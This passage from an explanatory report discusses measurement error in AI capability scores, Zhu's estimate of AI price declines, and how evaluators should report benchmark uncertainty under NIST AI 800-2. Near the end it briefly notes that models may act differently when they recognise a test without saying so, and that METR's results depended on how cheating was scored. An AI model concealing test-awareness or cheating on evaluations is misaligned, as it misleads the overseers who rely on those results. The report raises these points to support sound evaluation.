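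*Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* recommends including all important covariates in the calibration. For example, if capability rises over time, shrinking every AI model's estimate towards one overall average pulls old and new models together and hides some of the progress. Curved relationships are harder to estimate. In the simulations of *A generalisation of the method of regression calibration*, intervals for a straight-line effect had close to 95% coverage, but intervals for curvature often had too little coverage.

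### The price of AI at constant capability

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much these choices can matter. Zhu asks how fast the price of AI text and code services fell between January 2025 and July 2026. Following the posted price of each existing model gives a fall of only 0.07 a year in logs, or about 7%. But this method misses improvements in quality, because new models often cost about the same as the weaker ones they surpass.

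Zhu therefore estimates a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 AI models and runs a regression of the form

log price = α + βθ + δ_t

The month effect δ_t tracks price at constant capability. Its change over the period equals the change in average log price minus β times the change in average capability. The average posted price rose slightly over the period, so the whole estimated decline comes from the capability term. If β is too small, the estimated decline is too small as well.

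The standard errors of θ range from 0.033 to 3.337, with a median of 0.135. Zhu's main calibration shrinks each estimate towards the average for AI models that first appeared in the same month, with τ² = 0.275. The shrinkage factor is 0.94 at the median standard error and 0.02 at the largest, so a typical estimate hardly changes, while the least precise estimate moves almost all the way to its group's average.

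Zhu compares three ways of handling error in estimated capability. The first, which Zhu chose in advance, uses 20 plausible values per AI model, drawn without using price. The second is regression calibration, and the third treats point estimates as exact. The last column gives the results after Zhu removed six suspect benchmarks.

| Treatment | Price gradient, β | Annual fall in log price (95% interval) | Annual fall without six benchmarks |
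|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.56 | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.82 | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Point estimates | 1.00 | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

With all the benchmarks included, the three rates correspond to prices falling by about 40%, 53% and 59% a year. The calibration intervals include only the uncertainty from sampling prices, because Zhu calibrated once and kept the values fixed.

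Disagreement between the draws doesn't reliably show how much measurement error matters. In an earlier version of the analysis, this disagreement accounted for a median of only 4.9% of the variance of the monthly price movements, yet the choice of treatment changes the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.89. Leaving price out biases every set of draws in the same direction, so the bias doesn't appear in the between-draw variance, B.

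Zhu acknowledges that omitting price weakens the gradient under plausible values. But the three treatments do not fall in the order that the simple theory predicts. With classical measurement error, point estimates and plausible values drawn without the outcome should give equally flat slopes, and calibration should give a steeper one.

How the draws were made may explain part of this. Zhu fits the scale by maximum likelihood, and if the draws use no informative prior, each one adds noise of the same variance to an already noisy estimate. The attenuation factor is then τ²/(τ² + 2s²), or 0.67 instead of 0.80 in the earlier example.

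It is harder to explain why calibration gives a flatter gradient than point estimates do. Calibration gives badly measured AI models little influence on the gradient, so the gradient would fall if price rises faster with capability among those models than among the rest. The measurement errors may also be related to price, for example if developers publish flattering results mainly for their expensive models. In either case, correcting for error doesn't guarantee that the calibrated gradient of 0.75 is right.

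### The same order with different spacing

Ten anchor benchmarks link older and newer AI models on Zhu's scale. Zhu tested whether AI models of equal estimated ability but different release years scored differently on the same anchor, which would violate measurement invariance. Six of the nine anchors with enough data failed this test: MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag and GSM8K. Contamination could produce this pattern, but so could other differences between AI models from different years.

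Zhu then refitted the scale without the six. The new ranking of 496 AI models correlated at 0.998 with the old one, but the annual price declines shrank to 0.34, 0.35 and 0.38. With point estimates, the gradient fell from 1.00 to 0.48, while the gain in average capability hardly changed.

The ranking can stay the same while the price trend changes. For example, suppose two AI models are on sale in one period and two better ones replace them in the next, at the same two prices.

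| AI model | Period | Log price | Ability on scale A | Ability on scale B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, cheap | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old, expensive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| New, cheap | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| New, expensive | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.1 |

On scale A, each extra unit of ability raises log price by 1 within each period, and average ability rises by 2 between periods, so log price at constant ability falls by 2. On scale B, each extra unit raises log price by 0.67 and average ability rises by 1.6, so log price at constant ability falls by only 1.07. The results differ even though both scales rank the AI models identically, because a regression uses the distances between models, which rank correlation ignores.

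The same limitation applies to checking a scale against other rankings. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's index, which is good evidence that the two order AI models similarly but little evidence that they agree on the distances between models.

The lower rates mainly show how sensitive the price trend is to the choice of anchors. They aren't necessarily more accurate, because the remaining anchors may also be unsound. The audit's planned main test compared AI models released before and after each benchmark's publication. It could cover only three anchors, because the others were older than nearly all the AI models. It flagged all three, and none of them was among the six that Zhu removed.

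### Trend lines fitted to capability indices

In a plot of capability against release date, estimated ability is the outcome instead of the explanatory variable. Guidance from STRATOS, an initiative on statistical methods for observational studies, treats errors in outcomes and errors in explanatory variables separately. Independent errors in the outcome scatter the points more widely around the fitted line but don't flatten it, and the slope's ordinary standard error already reflects this scatter.

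The line can still be too flat if the estimates are posterior means that use the same prior for every year. Von Davier and colleagues found this effect when comparing two groups of simulated pupils whose true averages were 1.40 apart. With eight-item tests, the estimated gap was 1.11 using posterior means that ignored group membership and 1.35 using plausible values that included it. For a trend over time, the prior's average should therefore depend on release date.

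Errors in the links between benchmarks are more serious because they shift the estimated abilities of many AI models together. Suppose average ability appears to rise by 2.0 over two years, but the difficulty gap between the old and new benchmarks has a standard error of 0.3. The annual rate then has a standard error of at least 0.15, no matter how many AI models the analyst includes. The scatter around the trend line doesn't show this error. To include it, the analyst has to refit the line to each joint draw of abilities and benchmark parameters.

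Claims about acceleration depend even more on spacing. Yearly index values of 100, 110, 120 and 130 show steady progress, whereas 100, 105, 115 and 130 show progress speeding up, even though both series rank the years in the same order. An analyst claiming acceleration should refit the scale with different anchors and check whether the acceleration remains. Ho and colleagues ran a similar test by dropping random sets of benchmarks, but this may not reveal a problem that affects most of the older anchors at once.

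Noise can also distort a trend line drawn through record-setting AI models, because the highest estimate at any time is more likely to be too high than too low. On Zhu's scale, the typical standard error fell from 0.197 for AI models released in 2024 to 0.097 for those released in 2026. Early records may therefore be more inflated than recent ones, which would make progress look slower than it was.

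### Which treatment to use

Point estimates are reasonable when their errors are small compared with the differences between AI models. If λ is at least 0.95 for every model, the slope shrinks by at most about 5% in the classical case. Point estimates are also the right input for predicting the price of a new AI model from its published index value, provided that the new value is about as noisy as the old ones, because the flatter slope then gives the better prediction.

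Plausible values are better for estimating the underlying relationship when the analyst can include the outcome and every other variable in the draws. They also work for quantities such as the share of AI models above a threshold. If the draws omit the outcome, plausible values give at best a cautious estimate of a single relationship, and they can exaggerate the effects of other variables.

Regression calibration is defensible when the relationship is roughly linear, the error variances are credible and the errors are unrelated to the outcome. The analyst should repeat the calibration within each bootstrap sample so that the interval includes uncertainty about λ and μ. The analyst can also estimate the abilities and the regression in one model. Bhaktha and Lechner found that this worked about as well as plausible values, but it needs the original scores and more specialised software.

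For Zhu's data, plausible values drawn from a model that includes price would be a better test than any of the three treatments, but they wouldn't resolve the doubts about the anchors. Until those doubts are resolved, the range from 0.34 to 0.89 is more informative than any single interval. In all six central estimates, prices fall faster than the 0.07 a year found by tracking the prices of existing AI models, but without the six benchmarks, two of the three intervals include the possibility that prices didn't fall.

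## What an honest report of a score contains

An analyst who uses a published score, whether for a release decision or a price trend, can correct only for errors that the publisher describes. At the time of the test, the evaluator knows most of what the analyst needs and can write it down with little effort.

### The contents and the reason for each

| Contents | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Estimand | A score of 70% on 100 items can be nearly exact for those items and uncertain by nine points either way for the wider domain. |
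| Items and exclusions | Dropping items after seeing the results can raise a score, and the error depends on how many items remain. |
| Response model and priors | Allowing for guessing roughly halves the estimated ability of a model that passes 70 of 100 items. |
| Calibration set | Item parameters estimated from a dozen related AI models may not hold for others. |
| Interval and the errors it covers | An interval for question sampling leaves out errors from the prompt, scaffold and judge. |
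| Dependence checks | With an average residual correlation of 0.01, 100 items are worth about 50. |
| Results under other assumptions | Readers can see whether the conclusion depends on a choice they wouldn't have made. |
| Raw responses, where release is safe | Other people can regrade the answers, find faulty items and fit a different statistical model. |

Jo and Wilson propose a shorter "Evaluation Card" with four parts: what a higher score means, whether the tasks involve separate skills, which sources of variation the evaluator averages over or holds fixed, and whether the results change under another theory of capability. The card is useful for the first and seventh rows of the table, but it doesn't include the number of items or the raw responses.

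An honest report states how many items were scored, because readers who see only the benchmark's name may assume a larger number. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators who adjust prompts to get the best out of a model to do so on one set of items, as a rule of thumb 70–80% of the benchmark, and to report results only on the rest. On a 100-item benchmark this leaves about 25 items, so a score near 70% is uncertain by about 18 points either way, instead of nine with all 100 items.

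An honest report also states the scoring rule alongside the items. Under *pass@k*, a model passes an item if any of k attempts succeeds. A model with a 70% chance of solving each item in one attempt would score about 97% with three independent attempts.

For the interval, evaluators could borrow a rule from physical measurement. NIST's *Reporting Uncertainty* calls for a list of every component of the uncertainty, divided into those evaluated statistically and those evaluated by other means. It also calls for an explanation of how each component was evaluated and for the *coverage factor*, which is the number of standard errors the interval extends on either side of the estimate. In a benchmark report, the first group would usually include question sampling, and the second might include an expert's guess about how much a better scaffold would help. If nobody estimated the judge's error, evaluators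 should say so in the list, because readers may otherwise assume it is zero.

The network recommends keeping full logs of the model's answers and the judge's verdicts, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. One reason is that companies withdraw old models, including those that evaluators use as judges. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other US civil society groups, describes these withdrawals as a significant problem for the alliance's tests of racial bias in housing recommendations. An evaluator who has saved the old answers can have a new judge regrade them, which helps show whether a score changed because of the judge or because of the tested model.

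Publishing everything isn't always safe. Developers may train on published questions, and answers about weapons may be dangerous. In these cases, the evaluator can publish the score for each item without its text. Readers can use these scores to refit an item response model and look for dependence between items, but not to find a wrong answer key.

### Three reports of the same result

Suppose the 100 items are four-option reading questions, five on each of 20 passages, all with a = 1 and b = 0. An evaluator runs the test five times, and the AI model passes the same 70 questions each time. The usual report is a single sentence:

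> The model scored 70% on the benchmark.

This is true, but readers can't tell whether another model's 75% is better. A more careful-looking report can be worse:

> The model scored 70.0% (95% confidence interval 66.0% to 74.0%, n = 500).

The evaluator has pooled the five runs, although repeating the same questions gives no information about other questions, and has treated questions about the same passage as independent. The resulting interval is more misleading than the one-sentence report because it appears to account for the error, while the report plainly leaves it out.

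A better report might look like this (the exclusion and the calibration details are invented):

> The model passed 70 of 100 four-option reading questions. We estimate that it would pass 68% of similar questions on new passages (95% interval 55% to 79%). The test has 20 passages with five questions each. We removed one other passage before testing because its answer key was wrong. We ran the test five times with one prompt and no tools, and the model passed the same questions every time, so we count each question once. The estimate comes from a two-parameter logistic model with a standard normal prior, using item parameters from 400 AI models in 40 families. In those models' answers, questions on the same passage have a residual correlation of about 0.25, and the interval allows for this. If the questions were independent, it would be 60% to 77%. The interval covers the choice of passages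 and questions, but not other prompts, mistakes in the answer key or errors in the item parameters. Allowing for guessing barely changes expected accuracy but lowers estimated ability from 0.78 to 0.36. We have published the mark for every question and run, but withheld the questions to keep them out of training data.

The prior lowers the estimate from 70% to 68%. The interval is about three times as wide as the one from the pooled runs.

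### Uncertainty inside the model and about the model

The interval from 55% to 79% assumes that the statistical model is right, so it leaves out uncertainty about the model itself. The evaluator can see that uncertainty only by changing the model's assumptions. Each row below the first changes one of them.

| Analysis | Ability (95% interval) | Expected accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.78 (0.21 to 1.34) | 68% (55% to 79%) |
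| No prior | 0.85 (0.24 to 1.45) | 70% (56% to 81%) |
| Independent questions | 0.81 (0.39 to 1.22) | 69% (60% to 77%) |
| One-in-four chance of guessing correctly | 0.36 (−0.30 to 1.02) | 69% (57% to 80%) |

The last row keeps the same difficulties and discriminations, which a full recalibration would also change. Still, the table shows that the only assumption that matters much is independence for readers interested in expected accuracy, and guessing for those interested in ability.

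More data would reduce sampling uncertainty but not the uncertainty from the choice of statistical model. With 10,000 questions on 2,000 passages, every interval would be about a tenth as wide, but the ability estimates from the models with and without guessing would still be about 0.44 apart.

A report is clearer with the main interval in the headline, the alternatives in a table below it, and a sentence next to the table about whether the conclusion changes. In the earlier threshold example with k = 20, the conclusion does change, because the evaluator restricts the model under the main analysis but not if the questions are treated as independent. Merging the four intervals into a single range of 55% to 81% would be a mistake. None of the analyses gives that range as its 95% interval, and readers couldn't tell which assumption produced which end or whether more questions would narrow it.

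An evaluator can combine analyses by giving each one a probability and averaging their results with those probabilities as weights. The chance that ability exceeds the threshold of 1.2 was 0.072 in the analysis with dependence and 0.032 in the one without it. Equal weights give a combined chance of 0.052, just above the cut-off of 0.048, but putting 75% of the weight on independence lowers it to 0.042 and reverses the decision. A combined figure is therefore acceptable only if the report gives the weights. Here, the residual correlation within passages is a good reason to put little weight on independence.

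### NIST AI 800-2 and the responses to it

The main US guidance on such reports is the voluntary NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST released a first public draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network's advice still cited that draft in July, and NIST doesn't seem to have issued a final version since. NIST has renamed the centre that wrote the draft, which is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

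The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft identifies two additive sources of variation, the randomness of a model's answers and the hypothetical sampling of test items. It warns that prompt format and the task environment may add variation that the analysis doesn't account for. It also suggests reporting item-level results alongside totals, and it treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. These recommendations cover much of the checklist above. NIST AI 800-3, the separate report on statistical models, adds that evaluators should disclose their statistical assumptions.

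The Princeton researchers want the final version to treat reliability as a separate goal. They tested 14 AI models in more than 500 benchmark runs, running each task five times, and they think repeated runs should be a basic requirement. Two agents can both average 70% but differ in reliability. If one always passes the same 70% of tasks and the other has a 70% chance on every task, the first passes 70% of tasks in all five runs, while the second passes about 17%. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the second, which could fail any task.

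That is a better reason to repeat runs than precision, since repeated runs do little to narrow an interval for the wider domain. The researchers also ask for reports of the worst outcomes and how severe failures are, because average accuracy counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted production database as equally bad. They support releasing transcripts partly because of what they found in transcripts from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model, which the final scores would not have revealed. They describe their findings as preliminary and based on few benchmarks.

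NFHA asks for results broken down by legally protected groups, such as race or disability, when AI models are used in areas like housing and lending. Intervals matter more in these breakdowns because each group has fewer prompts. If a model passes 90% of 1,000 independent prompts, the standard error is about one point, but for a group with 50 of those prompts it is about four. Partial pooling would narrow the interval for the small group. It would also shrink the estimated gap between groups, which a discrimination test is meant to measure, so a report that uses pooling should also print the unpooled results.

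The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends running several trials per item and reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals with the results. But its advice on intervals is one sentence in a list of common problems, and interpreting results is outside the document's scope. A new evaluator would not learn from it why 66% to 74% is the wrong interval for the example above.

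### How evaluators report scores now

Most of the evidence on current practice consists of complaints and examples. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls the question of whether one model's lead is real or due to luck "surprisingly understudied". *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) argues that many evaluations lack the statistical rigour to support meaningful conclusions, and reanalyses a recent paper to show how to do better. Critics have asked why OpenAI leaves uncertainty out of most of its model evaluations.

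Some published results do come with intervals. Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models included simple confidence intervals for a number of benchmarks, although such intervals are too narrow when questions come in groups. METR comes closer to the kind of report described here by publishing intervals for its time horizons and showing how much they depend on its modelling choices.

A single figure is still the easiest thing to pass on. FedScoop reported on DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions about chemistry with possible harmful uses, which Scale AI developed in partnership with NIST's renamed centre. Scale AI tested about 30 models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the top performers reached roughly 67%. If the questions are independent and each model answered them once, 67% has a 95% interval of about 63% to 71%. That is narrow enough to separate the top models from typical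 ones, but probably not from each other. It would be unfair to judge Scale AI's methods by a news article, but many readers will see only the article.

None of this shows how common the omission is. Much better evidence would be a count of how many of this year's system cards (the reports developers publish with new models) give intervals, numbers of runs and methods.

### Objections to fuller reports

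Many readers want one number. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform third-party credentialing, regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting, and that some of the people who use them are not technical. Few insurers will read about residual correlations, so the headline can be "about 68% on similar questions, probably between 55% and 79%", with the details underneath for anyone who wants to check it. If the reader can use only one number, the score is often not the best choice. For a decision about a dangerous ability, knowing that the model has a 7% chance of exceeding the threshold is more useful than knowing that it answered 70% of the questions correctly. Where safety benchmarks measure separate abilities, no single number can replace the separate results.

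Another objection, that complex statistical models hide choices, is partly right. Few readers can tell whether a prior with a scale of 0.1 is harmless, and an evaluator who tries many analyses can publish the one that looks best. The plain average also involves choices, such as giving every item equal weight, but readers can recalculate it by hand. So a report based on a latent variable model should print the plain average next to the estimate and explain any large difference. The evaluator should also choose the main analysis and its alternatives before seeing the results. The International Network describes *preregistration* as best practice, which here means documenting and approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before starting work on the model. This stops the evaluator from choosing assumptions to suit the result, though the assumptions may still be wrong.

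The most serious objection is that an interval gives false assurance about validity, because even a narrow interval can surround a score that measures the wrong thing. In NFHA's housing test, people who checked the raw data by hand found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and the International Network warns that a model can do so without mentioning it in its answers. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating.

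Evaluators should include the interval, because without it readers would have to guess about precision as well as validity. But a report with a page on the interval and a line on what the test measures misleads readers. Evaluators should describe the evidence for validity just as prominently, including how many answers people checked by hand and what they found. If they checked 50 answers and the grader was wrong on three, readers know that grading errors could matter about as much as sampling error on a large benchmark. If nobody checked any, the evaluator should say so.

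### When a plain average is the better report

For the reading test, a plain average would do nearly as well as the latent variable model. With the same allowance for related questions on each passage, the average's 95% interval around 70% runs from about 57% to 83%, compared with 56% to 81% from the two-parameter model without a prior. The average doesn't need item parameters, so poor calibration can't affect it.

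The simple average is the better score to report if every AI model answered the same items, readers care about accuracy on items like these, and there are few unrelated models to calibrate on. NIST also considers its interval valid for accuracy on the wider domain, though less precise than it could be. With fewer than a few hundred items, the evaluator should use one of the intervals that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small benchmarks or, if the items are related, an interval that accounts for the groups.

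Such a report can leave out the response model, the priors and the calibration set, but it still needs the other entries in the checklist. For the reading test, it could be short: "The model correctly answered 70 of 100 questions about 20 passages. On similar questions about new passages, we expect it to score between 57% and 83%. We tested one prompt, and five runs gave identical results." An evaluator who later wants to compare this model with one tested on different questions will need the item response model, and can fit it to the published marks.
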